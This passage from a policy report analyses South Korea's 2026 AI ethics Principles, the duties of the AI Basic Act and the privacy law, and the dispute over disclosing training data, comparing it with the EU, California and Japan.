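| Employer | Understand the criteria; decide which judgements recruiters will make | Compare scores with other information; intervene if necessary | Accept responsibility for its part in the decision; help to find the cause of any harm |
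| Applicant | Find out how others will process personal data | Ask for corrections to personal data if necessary | Ask for an explanation and, if necessary, a review |
| State | Set standards for performance and explanations | Investigate discrimination in employment | Explain which remedies are available |

If the employer is a public body, it should also publish its use of the tool and have a procedure for human review. It cannot pass its responsibility on to the vendor.

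The annex is less clear about who should deal with the applicant. It assigns the tasks of informing affected persons and preparing explanations to the provider, but the vendor may never have contact with applicants. The employer does, yet its list under explainability only includes understanding the criteria, not explaining them to others. The wording of the principles is a stronger basis for the employer's role, because both transparency sentences apply to all AI actors. The advice to request an explanation is in the list for users, although the applicant has never used the tool. The explanatory paragraph resolves most of the doubt by referring to the person the decision concerns, but a separate row for affected persons would have been clearer.

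Suppose the applicant now asks why the score was low, and the vendor replies that the scoring method is a trade secret. Both can cite the same part of the annex. Under it, the vendor should help the applicant understand the criteria and main grounds of the decision, while also considering information that needs protection, including personal data, security, trade secrets and intellectual property. The joint ministries do not say which consideration should prevail.

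A compromise will often be possible. The vendor could explain, without revealing the tool's code or the exact weight of each factor, that the tool checked for a particular licence and three years of experience and found neither. This would probably be enough, since the annex calls for the criteria and main grounds rather than a full account of how the tool works. The applicant could then point out a mistake, such as a licence the tool had overlooked.

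Such an explanation would not help much if the applicant suspected discrimination. A 55-year-old who believes that the tool marks down older people needs to know how applicants of other ages scored. The vendor could object that these figures would expose its method, and the employer could object that they would reveal other applicants' personal data. Average scores for each age group would avoid most of the privacy problem, but the annex does not make it the vendor's or employer's role to give them to applicants. A government investigation may be more effective, because officials could examine the data without passing it to competitors. The government should also set standards for how much explanation people receive, but the Principles set no deadline for doing so. Unless a binding law gives the applicant a right to more, the vendor can decide in practice how much to disclose.

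## What does South Korean law already require of AI companies?

The AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, label generative AI output, manage the risks of very large models, and take extra precautions with high-impact systems. Privacy law also limits how companies use personal data. The Science Ministry has put off most fines under the Act until January 2027 at the earliest.

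### Article 27 and the legal status of the Principles

Article 27 allows the government to draw up and publish ethical principles for AI. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the US technology think tank ITIF, such principles cover safety, reliability and accessibility. The ministries went beyond that list in the 2026 Principles, which also cover privacy, accountability and transparency.

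As enacted in 2025, the article also gives the science minister an advisory role when a central government agency or a local government writes or revises its own AI ethics standards. The minister may recommend changes or comment on how well the standards fit the national principles, but cannot veto them. The Interior Ministry's six principles for the public sector date from before the Act took effect, so the science minister can first use this power on them when the Interior Ministry revises them.

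According to the joint ministries, the Principles issued under this article have "no legally binding force" and do "not replace laws", and the annex adds no "new duties".

The next few articles of the Act also cover voluntary measures. Companies, universities and research institutes may set up their own AI ethics committees, which can check compliance, look into human rights concerns and train staff, according to ITIF. These voluntary committees are the Act's closest equivalent to the internal audits that Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy requested at the August forum. The government also supports voluntary certification of AI systems and can help smaller firms with the cost.

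### Which companies the Act covers

The binding duties begin at Article 31 and apply to "AI business operators". Some operators develop AI themselves, such as OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Others build products on someone else's model. In a February 2026 newsletter, Shin & Kim give the example of Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service. The duties do not apply to users, who only use AI output in their own content. A film-maker who generates a clip with OpenAI's video tool Sora would normally be a user.

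The Principles go further than the Act by suggesting 36 roles for users. In the hiring example, the vendor of the screening tool is an operator, but the employer probably is not if it uses the tool only to choose its own staff and offers no AI product or service to others. The employer's tasks under the Principles would then have little support in the Act.

Public bodies can also be operators when they develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The Act exempts AI that serves only national defence or security. It covers conduct abroad that affects the market or users in South Korea, so it can apply to foreign companies with no office in the country.

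Larger foreign operators without a South Korean address must appoint a domestic representative, who submits safety results to the Science Ministry and deals with it on high-impact AI. The details are in the Enforcement Decree, a set of rules that the cabinet adopted to implement the Act. White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, lists the conditions, any one of which is enough:

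- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million South Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order.

The last condition was broader in the draft, where an order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident was enough. In the final version, the operator must have disobeyed an order and received a fine.

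### Notice and labels

Article 31 requires an operator offering generative or high-impact AI to tell users in advance that the product uses AI. The operator must also indicate that generative AI produced an output. If sounds, images or video are hard to tell from reality, the operator must ensure that users can clearly recognise that an AI system made them. For artistic and creative works, the operator may place the notice where it does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

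The Science Ministry's guidelines give operators more freedom in how they label output that stays inside their own apps than output that users can download or share, according to a legal briefing published by Chambers. The distinction makes sense because people who receive a shared image may never have seen the notice in the app.

ITIF opposes compulsory labels, arguing that bad actors can easily remove them and that South Koreans will still meet unlabelled AI content on foreign platforms. Users might then wrongly rely on labels to judge what they can trust. ITIF would prefer voluntary standards for recording the source and history of all digital content, whether people or AI made it. This is a serious objection to labels as a defence against deliberate deception. It matters less for a customer service chatbot, whose operator has little reason to hide the use of AI once the law requires notice.

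Article 31 protects users, whereas the transparency principle also covers affected persons. A job applicant who never uses the screening tool is therefore not entitled to notice under this article. Proposed amendments to the Fair Hiring Procedure Act would require companies that use AI in hiring to disclose it to applicants.

### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results to the Science Ministry.

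The Enforcement Decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform when training a model. A developer running 10,000 chips nonstop, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

White & Case confirms the number in the final Decree but appears to be mistaken in giving it as a rate per second and tying it to high-impact AI. The Future of Privacy Forum and ITIF describe Article 32 as a duty based on training computation and separate from the high-impact rules. A very large general-purpose model can therefore fall under Article 32 even if nobody uses it in hospitals or hiring.

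ITIF objects to the threshold itself. Computation measures the resources that go into a model rather than the effects of using it, and developers can make a model much more powerful after training with little extra computation. A fixed number also becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. ITIF wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test models after release in the settings where people use them. Such tests would give better evidence of actual harm, but they would come too late for dangers that arise during development or testing, such as those in the incidents of 2026. A threshold also lets developers work out before training whether the duties will apply.

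For these models, the Act goes further than the Principles by requiring providers to report the results of their risk assessments. Under the safety principle, providers should examine large-scale risks but are not asked to report the results to anyone.

### Duties for high-impact AI

A system that puts life, safety or basic rights at stake counts as high-impact AI only if someone uses it in a listed area. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act as passed, gives these areas:

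- energy supply, drinking water production, and nuclear materials and facilities;
- health care services and medical devices;
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgements that strongly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments;
- transport vehicles, facilities and systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service;
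- assessment of children from early childhood to secondary education;
- other areas that the government adds by presidential decree.

Some of these areas are narrower than they may appear. The education entry does not mention universities. The biometric entry concerns criminal investigations and arrests, so it would not cover a shop that uses face recognition to identify regular customers, though another entry could.

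Under Article 33, the operator decides in advance whether its system is high-impact and may ask the Science Ministry to confirm. The draft Decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with extensions for complex cases, and allowed the operator to ask for a second review. ITIF found nothing in the Act or the draft on whether operators must repeat their assessment every year or after a major update. A system could become high-impact as customers find new uses for it, and its operator might not notice.

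An operator of high-impact AI must then do the following, according to Future of Privacy Forum:

- run a risk management plan;
- have a plan for explaining results as far as is technically possible, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data;
- protect users;
- ensure human oversight;
- keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable;
- follow any further safety and reliability requirements from the national AI committee.

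The draft Decree also proposed that operators publish the main parts of their risk management and user protection measures, except trade secrets, and keep the documents for five years. These duties resemble several suggestions in the annex to the Principles, but the ministry can enforce the duties by investigating companies and ordering them to comply. Operators of high-impact AI must already disclose an overview of their training data, though it need not identify individual works.

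Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor to" assess how a system may affect fundamental rights. Future of Privacy Forum reads this as encouraging impact assessments without requiring them, which fits the wording better than ITIF's description of them as compulsory. Operators do have a commercial incentive to carry one out, because public bodies buying high-impact AI should give priority to assessed products. A company that sells only to private customers has less reason to do so. Under the draft Decree, an assessment would name the groups affected, the rights at risk, the likely effects and the planned remedies.

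ITIF doubts that this documentation will improve the systems themselves. It argues that operators may treat the paperwork as a formality, and that the law should instead set measurable standards of safety, fairness and reliability. The reliability principle comes closer to this than Article 34 does because it includes a minimum performance standard, but nobody can penalise a company for missing that standard.

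### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. It applies to three kinds of conduct:

- failing to give users the required notice;
- failing to appoint a domestic representative;
- disobeying a corrective order or, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds, refusing a government inspection.

An operator can be fined for poor risk management only if it disobeys an order from the Science Ministry to stop or correct a breach. The ministry can demand documents and inspect the premises if it suspects that the operator has neglected its safety duties, and it can issue the order if it confirms that there was a breach.

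The fines are small for a large company. A foreign operator with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the threshold for needing a domestic representative, would pay at most 0.003% of that revenue for a single fine. According to White & Case, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Such an order would usually cost an operator of that size far more than a fine.

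The Science Ministry is not yet using most of these powers. In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, it promised a grace period of at least one year before it would impose fines. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027. Chambers reports that the ministry expects to investigate or fine operators during this time only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations.

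The Act's duties are already legally binding on operators. But when the government approved the Principles in August 2026, a company faced little immediate risk of a fine for breaching either the Act or the Principles. The Act will give companies a stronger incentive to comply once routine enforcement begins.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

The National Assembly approved an amendment to the Act on 31 December 2025. The government promulgated the amendment as Act No. 21311 on 20 January 2026, two days before the main Act took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment renamed the national AI committee and widened its mandate, defined "training data", and created a legal basis for AI research institutes.

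Judging by the Act's structure, the amendment did little to extend companies' duties. In KLRI's amended table of contents, all the new articles are in the chapter on technology and industry, and they cover research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness, Articles 27 to 36, has no new articles.

The cabinet adopted the Enforcement Decree on 21 January 2026. The Science Ministry had released a first draft in September 2025 after more than 70 rounds of consultation, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. After the Act took effect, the ministry published five guidelines. According to Shin & Kim, they cover transparency, safety, how to identify high-impact AI, the responsibilities of its operators, and impact assessments. The ministry also planned to start a task force in February to review the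 Act and the guidelines, so companies may face revised rules by the time the grace period ends.

In January 2026, South Korea also promulgated amendments to its law on information and communications networks, which are due to take effect six months later. They require companies to notify the communications regulator when they provide AI-based recommendation services, and they extend the law to people who use AI to provide or pass on information. Lawmakers have also proposed changes on election manipulation, AI-made content and copyright. The copyright proposals are relevant to the dispute over training data.

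### Personal data and the amendment of August 2026

The Personal Information Protection Act already restricts how AI developers can use personal data. A company that lawfully collected data for one purpose, such as delivering an order, needs separate consent or another legal basis to use it for something else. In practice, developers have often had to use data that no longer directly identifies people. The act also gives individuals rights to consent and to know in relation to AI, according to Yang Seung-yeop's article on the AI Basic Act and social security, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*.

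Some companies could already obtain temporary exemptions through a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for testing new products under set conditions. They have used it to develop self-driving robots and systems that prevent telephone fraud, which may need original video or voice recordings. Approval lasts two to four years.

On 20 August 2026, one day before the date on the Principles, the National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a permanent route. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), a press release from the Personal Information Protection Commission, companies will be able to use lawfully collected personal data to develop AI in either of two situations:

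- development would be difficult or substantially limited with only anonymised or pseudonymised data;
- the data is necessary for developing AI in the public interest.

The commission will review each planned use, more quickly if the technology is the same as or similar to one it has already reviewed. Companies must adopt stronger safeguards and disclose the use in their privacy policies. If they process sensitive data or unique identifiers that could significantly affect people's rights, they must also assess the risks and plan how to reduce them.

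The English version of the press release, an unofficial translation, joins the two situations with "or". An earlier bill described by Future of Privacy Forum was stricter because all its conditions had to be met, including a suitable purpose, minimal risk of harm and confirmation by the commission. If the translation is accurate, a company developing an ordinary commercial product could qualify just because anonymised data would not work well enough. Much will then depend on how strictly the commission reviews applications and on the detailed rules it has yet to write.

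The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so not before late February 2027. It is also in tension with the Principles, which ask AI actors to process personal data only for a set purpose. For example, a photo service that collected pictures to store them might gain permission to train a model on them. The training would be lawful, but customers could still argue that it departed from the privacy principle, and the company could reply that the commission had approved a new purpose. The Principles do not settle this question, but the permission would prevail in law.

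### How far the law backs each principle

An unnamed industry official said in August that companies developing AI already had to do most of what is in the Principles. That is nearly true for privacy and much of transparency, but wrong for fairness and inclusiveness, where the AI Basic Act does little more than encourage impact assessments. The law backs most of the other principles only for high-impact AI or the largest models.

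The table compares the principles with the AI Basic Act and the Personal Information Protection Act. "Largely backed" means legal duties match most of a principle's content, even if some AI systems fall outside them. "Partly backed" means legal duties match only some of the content or apply only to certain powerful or sensitive systems. General laws, such as those on discrimination, negligence and fraud, may also apply to any of the principles.

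| Legal backing | Principle | Main legal duties | What rests mainly on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely backed | Privacy protection | Have a legal basis for using personal data; respect individuals' rights; meet the conditions for using data to develop AI | Individuals' care with other people's information |
| Largely backed | Transparency | Give notice of generative and high-impact AI; label generative output; explain high-impact results | Notice to affected persons who are not users; explanations for other AI; sources of protected works |
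| Partly backed | Human-centeredness | Ensure human oversight of high-impact AI | Avoiding manipulation and overreliance |
| Partly backed | Accountability | Keep records and protect users of high-impact AI; appoint a domestic representative | Prompt remedies; greater responsibility for powerful companies |
| Partly backed | Safety | Manage the risks of high-impact AI and the largest models | Safeguards for other systems |
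| Partly backed | Reliability | Document measures that make high-impact AI reliable | Minimum performance standards; limits on what agents can access |
| Resting on goodwill | Fairness and inclusiveness | No specific duty; the Act encourages impact assessments for high-impact AI | Checks for bias; accessible design; participation |

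## Why do companies object to disclosing training data?

Companies that build AI models worry that disclosing their training data would give away trade secrets, invite copyright claims and help competitors. Authors, publishers and newspapers answer that they cannot license, refuse or charge for uses of their work that they do not know about. South Korean lawmakers have not settled the dispute, and the Principles address it in one sentence of the annex.

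### What the Principles ask of providers

In one of the voluntary provider roles under transparency, the joint ministries ask for "necessary information" on protected material, such as its source and use. The two sentences on transparency in the Principles themselves do not mention training data.

The suggestion leaves providers to decide who receives the information and how detailed it is. Two neighbouring roles specify who should receive information, but this one does not, so a provider could publish the information or send it only to an author who asks. The ministries also do not define "necessary", so a developer that trained a model on ten years of a newspaper's archive could say that it used news articles, name the newspaper, or list every article, and claim in each case to have followed the annex.

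Authors can reasonably claim to be among the recipients, since a novelist whose book a developer used in training would count as an affected person. In the preamble, the ministries also list fair compensation for data and creative works used in training among the problems AI has raised for society.

The annex does not mention payment or licences under any of its roles. The advice to consider trade secrets and intellectual property comes under explainability, but its wording is broad enough to cover training data, so a developer could cite it as a reason to disclose less.

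The ministries may have softened the passage after the forum on 14 August, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Kim Mi-jeong and Money Today both reported that the second draft included training-data disclosure in the transparency principle, but neither quoted the wording. In the week after the forum, the ministries may have moved the passage to the annex and replaced "disclosure" with "necessary information". Such a change is plausible because the Science Ministry had promised to take account of comments from the forum. The passage may equally have been in the annex all along, with speakers using "the transparency principle" loosely to mean the whole chapter.

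### Kakao's objection

Kim Kyung-hoon of Kakao asked the government to think carefully about training data disclosure, because the extent of disclosure affects copyright, trade secrets and industrial competitiveness. According to Kim Mi-jeong, Kim Kyung-hoon did not oppose the Principles as a whole and said Kakao could use them to re-examine its internal ethics rules and risk management.

Neither report on the forum explains how disclosure would cause harm in each of these areas, but the likely reasons are easy to infer.

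The most straightforward objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. South Korean law protects business information as a trade secret only if it is not publicly known, has economic value of its own and is kept secret by its owner, so publishing it permanently ends the protection. Developers can buy similar chips and read the same research papers, so much of the difference between two models may come from which data developers choose, in what proportions they mix it and how they clean it. If a company disclosed that its model answers legal questions well because it was trained on a particular collection of court rulings, a competitor could buy the same collection.

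Some of this information is more sensitive than the rest. A competitor would learn very little from the name of a large news site, since most developers would think of using it anyway. A competitor would learn much more from the proportions and cleaning methods, but an author has little need to know them.

The copyright concern is mainly about lawsuits. Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits in a single month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a review for the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners. A developer that names its sources makes it easier for their owners to sue. Under a voluntary standard, its competitors can avoid that risk by not disclosing theirs. A company could have good reason to resist a voluntary request even if it would accept a legal duty that applied to all its competitors.

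Fear of a lawsuit is a weak argument for secrecy if the data's owner has a valid claim. The argument is stronger while the law is unsettled, because a developer may pay legal costs for years before a court finds that it did nothing wrong.

Following the annex could also put a South Korean company at a competitive disadvantage, because it could reveal its data sources to foreign developers that do not follow the annex. The size of this disadvantage depends on what other countries' laws already require those developers to disclose.

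Money Today reported that Kim Kyung-hoon also feared the passage could influence legislation still under debate. The fear had some basis, since Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, told the same forum that legislation would support the Principles. Lawmakers could come to treat a sentence written by officials as an agreed starting point. But leaving the sentence out would have favoured developers, who can keep training models without telling the data's owners until there is a rule, and each new model makes the practice harder to reverse.

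### What other companies and trade bodies argue

Press reports name only one company representative, Kim Kyung-hoon, as objecting to the passage. Trade bodies have said more about the underlying question of whether developers should need permission to train on other people's work.

Three of them spoke at a meeting with copyright holders on 15 January 2026, hosted by the National AI Strategy Committee, the government's highest AI policy body. Asia Economy's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds* (2026) reports their arguments:

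- Park Yeon-jeong of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association (KOSA) said that small and medium-sized firms could not realistically obtain permission for each work.
- Choi Ji-young of the Korea Startup Forum said that Japan was moving quickly on AI policy, and that South Korea could lose control of its own industry if it concentrated too much on copyright disputes.
- Cho Young-gi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would accept an official formula for compensation, and said that start-ups with little money would struggle with the procedures.

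These are objections to seeking permission and paying, and only some of them apply to disclosure. A developer can state which websites it copied without negotiating with their owners. The objection about small firms also applies to disclosure, because they would have to keep records.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, goes further and argues that training on works without permission can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some unlicensed copying. In its response to a Korea Copyright Commission survey, CCIA (2024) said that training extracts facts, patterns and trends, which copyright does not protect. It also said that the copies developers make during training do not replace the originals in the market because the public never sees them, and that any single work usually has a limited effect on a large model.

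If CCIA is right that training is fair use, developers don't need copyright owners' permission and don't have to pay them, so a list of works would give owners little they could use in court. But fair use depends on facts, including how much a developer copied and for what purpose, and owners cannot contest those facts without knowing them. CCIA relied on American scholars' reading of American cases, which South Korean courts are free to reject.

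### What authors, publishers and news organisations reply

At the January meeting, copyright holders demanded compensation and a say in the rules. Shin Han-soo of the Korea Newspaper Association called data the private property of copyright holders. Kim Si-yul of the Korean Publishers Association said AI development should not depend on their sacrifice. Jung Jae-hong of the Korea Broadcasting Writers Association called fair use a pretext for taking writers' assets, according to Asia Economy.

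None of them is reported to have asked explicitly for disclosure, but their demands would be hard to meet without it. A newspaper cannot charge a developer for using its archive if it does not know whether the archive was used, and a writer who has refused permission cannot tell whether the developer complied.

Events later in 2026 showed the difficulty. *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (Cheon Young-cheol, 2026), a column in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, reports that 21 books by Korean authors were on a list from a US class action against Anthropic over pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion for about 480,000 works, an average of about US$3,100 each before legal costs, and a court gave final approval in July. The Korean titles include Han Kang's *Human Acts* and Shin Kyung-sook's *Please Look After Mom*. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea, a public body that promotes Korean writing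 abroad, informed the authors and offered to help them get compensation.

These authors found out because American plaintiffs had sued and a settlement required a list of works. They would not have found out through any South Korean rule. The list identifies books that Anthropic had obtained as pirated copies, but it does not establish that the company trained a model on each one.

According to Cheon, copyright holders' biggest problem is that they can rarely confirm how an AI company obtained a book or whether it trained on it. In 2026, companies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere asked Kyobo Book Centre, a large bookseller, to sell them single copies of a great many Korean books. Kyobo refused, suspecting that the buyers might want them for AI training. Other online bookshops received similar enquiries that did not lead to sales. The Korean Publishers Association has begun asking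 bookshops, distributors and publishers about suspicious bulk orders. In October, the Korean Publishers Society, another trade group, started collecting signatures for an appeal for fair payment.

Kyobo's suspicion may be wrong, since a library or a reseller could also order one copy of everything. The publishers' survey shows that when developers disclose nothing, publishers try to infer from sales orders what an AI company could easily have told them.

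How a developer acquired a work can also decide a court case. ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록* (2026) reports a talk on two American rulings from 2025, given by Steven Tepp, a former lawyer at the US Copyright Office, at a copyright forum in Seoul on 12 November. In the Anthropic case, the court found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but that obtaining pirated copies was infringement. In a case against Meta, the court took seriously the possibility that AI-made books would reduce authors' income, but the authors lost because they had too little evidence of actual harm.

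The source of a work, which the annex asks providers to state, was therefore decisive in one of these cases. Knowing the source would not have helped the authors in the other case, who needed evidence about their sales, so disclosure removes only one of the obstacles to a claim. Tepp also pointed out that large publishers already sign licences with AI companies, while individual writers, photographers and composers rarely receive anything. They may need a new system of payment as well as more information.

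### South Korean proposals on training and copyright

The government's main plan for copyright dates from December 2025, when the National AI Strategy Committee published an AI action plan. It divides works into groups, as Asia Economy describes:

- **Works with a known owner and an existing market**, such as news, books, music and video: developers should negotiate before using them, and "use first, compensate later" does not apply.
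- **Works with no clear owner or no market**, such as many online posts: the government would help owners to refuse, and make it easier for others to use works whose owners have not refused.
- **Uses that serve the public interest and the wider AI industry**: the government would promote fair use, for example in its project to build independent South Korean AI models.

Disclosure matters to every part of this plan. A newspaper needs it to find out whether a developer skipped the negotiation. The writer of an online post needs it to check that a developer honoured their refusal. In a fair use dispute, both sides need to know what the developer copied. The committee's plan, as presented in January, gives owners these options but doesn't say how they would learn that a developer had used their work.

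The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, which is responsible for copyright, planned to prepare a revision of the Copyright Act by the second quarter of 2026. It and other agencies, including the Science Ministry, also planned to publish standard licensing contracts for AI training by the third quarter. In November, however, the ministry still described its work on the law as research. ZDNet Korea quotes Choi Young-jin, the ministry's head of copyright policy, as saying officials were seeking a reasonable balance between AI development and creators' rights.

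The Culture Ministry has made more progress with a platform it plans to build by the end of 2026. Developers will be able to look up who owns a work, on what terms they can license it, and whether the owner accepts AI training. It will start with writing and music. The platform should reduce the cost KOSA complained of, because developers currently have to gather this information from separate authors, publishers and collecting societies. But an owner who refuses AI training will still have no way to find out whether developers used the work anyway.

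The ministry also wants people who register a copyright to state whether they used AI and for which parts of the work. It plans to change the enforcement decree and rules to require this, and to finish the related work by early 2027. A songwriter registering a song would then have to disclose more about AI than a developer that trained a model on the song.

Proposals to amend the AI Basic Act have tended to make data easier to use. An Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. On 26 June, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and other members introduced one that would state in law that developers may use non-personal training data. None of the bills An describes would require a company to disclose what it trained on.

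In October, the cabinet approved an amendment on data from government projects, according to Kim Mi-jeong's report *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026). Anyone who builds training data in such a project will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public data site (Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, 2026). The state will also provide a single place to locate public and private datasets. This makes training data visible only if it was built with public support.

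New duties on private developers would probably come through amendments to an existing law. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other current laws before drafting new ones, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The Copyright Act is an obvious candidate, but lawmakers have other copyright issues to consider. A Copyright Commission seminar planned for 20 November was to discuss protecting actors and singers from AI imitations, according to ZDNet Korea's *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* (2026).

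Kim Kyung-hoon was therefore right that the legislation was unsettled, and it was still unsettled three months later. The passage in the Principles has not visibly moved the debate towards compulsory disclosure, although three months is a short time to judge by.

### What disclosure can mean in practice

Both sides talk about "disclosure" as if it were one thing, but a developer can disclose training data at very different levels of detail. Suppose that a developer downloaded a Korean novel from a pirate website and used it to train a model. The novelist might learn any of the following:

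- **From a list of works:** the title of the novel.
- **From a list of sources:** the address of the pirate website.
- **From a summary by category:** that the developer used books, some of them under copyright.
- **From a reply to a request:** whether this particular novel was in the data.
- **From a confidential report to a regulator:** nothing directly, although the regulator could investigate.

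A list of works is the most useful to authors but takes the most effort to produce. A developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, can record each page's address automatically. Identifying the works on those pages and their owners is much harder. At five minutes per item, identifying ten million items by hand would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 people working for a year. Software can do some of this, but ownership is often unclear even to specialists, which is why the Culture Ministry is building its platform.

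Answering individual requests avoids most of that cost, since the developer searches only for the works people ask about. But an author must already suspect a particular developer before making a request. A search for the exact text could also miss an edited or translated copy.

### The EU's public summary

The European Union chose a list of sources combined with a summary. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In July 2025, the European Commission published the template that they must follow. A provider has to state:

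- the types of data, such as text or images, and the approximate amount of each;
- the names of large public datasets;
- whether it has licences from copyright holders, without naming them;
- the names of its crawlers, the period of collection, and the most important web domains;
- whether it used data from its own users or data generated by AI;
- what it did to respect copyright holders' refusals and to remove illegal content.

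The "most important" domains are the top 10% by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large provider that copied material from two million domains would name 200,000 of them. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a poet's personal website.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

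The summary supports the right of copyright holders under EU law to refuse to let commercial developers copy their works for automated analysis. It helps them see which developers collected material from their sites. South Korea has no equivalent rule on refusals, which gives some weight to the argument that lawmakers should decide what rights copyright holders have before deciding what information they need to use those rights.

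### California's training-data law

California requires less detail about sources. Its Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to people in the state to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, even for systems released as early as 2022. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

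A developer can meet much of the law's disclosure requirement with general statements. An author would learn almost nothing from "publicly available web pages, some of which are under copyright", although the law's reference to sources and owners could support a demand for more detail. The law sets no fine of its own, so enforcement depends on broader laws such as the state's unfair competition law.

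xAI, the developer of the Grok models, objected even to this. It sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The lawsuit suggests that a less detailed summary would not end every objection about trade secrets, and the judge's decision suggests that a company needs to specify which secrets it would lose.

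### Japan's "comply or explain" code

The Japanese government has been working on a voluntary code that is more demanding of companies than the Principles. The draft *プリンシプル・コード* sets out measures on transparency and intellectual property for companies that develop AI systems for the public or provide AI services. It draws partly on the EU's AI Act and partly on "comply or explain" codes for investors. Under that approach, a company may decline to follow a principle but must explain why.

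The draft was still under discussion in April 2026. Associations of publishers, broadcasters and record companies submitted their views to a government study group, according to the minutes of the AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026). An electronics industry association also sent a document, which officials gave only to members of the group.

Japan's government is drafting transparency measures even though the country's copyright law already allows developers to analyse works for many AI purposes without permission. This weakens the argument that disclosure must wait for a decision on training. The Korea Startup Forum presented Japan as a competitor moving ahead while South Korea argued about copyright, but Japan may end up requiring more disclosure from its companies than South Korea does.

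### How far each design meets Kakao's concerns

The table shows how Kakao's three practical concerns apply to each kind of disclosure, assuming that every rule except Japan's code is compulsory and that developers comply.

| Design | Trade secrets | Copyright claims | Competitiveness | Value to an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of every work | High risk | High exposure | High cost, especially for small firms | High |
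| EU template | Moderate risk; no exact proportions or licence partners | Exposure mainly to owners of large sites | Low extra cost for firms already selling in the EU | Moderate; low for small sites |
| California's law | Low to moderate risk | Limited exposure | Low cost | Low |
| Reply to a request | Low risk if the developer limits bulk requests | Exposure to owners who ask | Moderate cost; depends on the number of requests | High for authors who know whom to ask |
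| Confidential report to a regulator | Low risk if the regulator keeps it secure | Little direct exposure | Moderate cost | Low unless the regulator acts |
| Japan's code | Low risk; a company can explain why it withholds something | Depends on what the company discloses | Low cost | Varies by company |

Trade secrets look like the easiest concern to address. The EU template leaves out most of what a competitor would want, such as the exact data mixture and the details of how a developer cleaned the data. A South Korean rule could leave out the same information and still require companies to name their main sources.

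Competitiveness is also less of a problem than it first appears. American, Chinese and South Korean developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU already have to publish the summary. If South Korea accepted the same document, they would have little more to do. The extra work would fall on firms that sell only in South Korea, and a shorter list would reduce it for the small ones.

Copyright claims are different because no disclosure rule can remove that risk and still be useful to authors. Novelists want to know whether their books were used so they can ask for payment or object, and either may lead to a claim. A developer that trained only on licensed or free material would have little to fear. For other developers, the size of the risk depends on how courts and lawmakers treat unlicensed training, which a disclosure rule cannot settle.

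In South Korea, combining a summary like the EU's with replies to individual requests would probably give authors the most information with the least harm to developers. Large publishers and newspapers could use the summary to see where to look, while a poet whose website is too small to appear in it could send a request. The Science Ministry could introduce a modest version without new legislation. Its planned guide could define "necessary information" as the main sources plus an answer to any copyright owner who asks, which would also give Kakao a clearer definition to respond to if it objects.

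## Could voluntary principles become binding rules?

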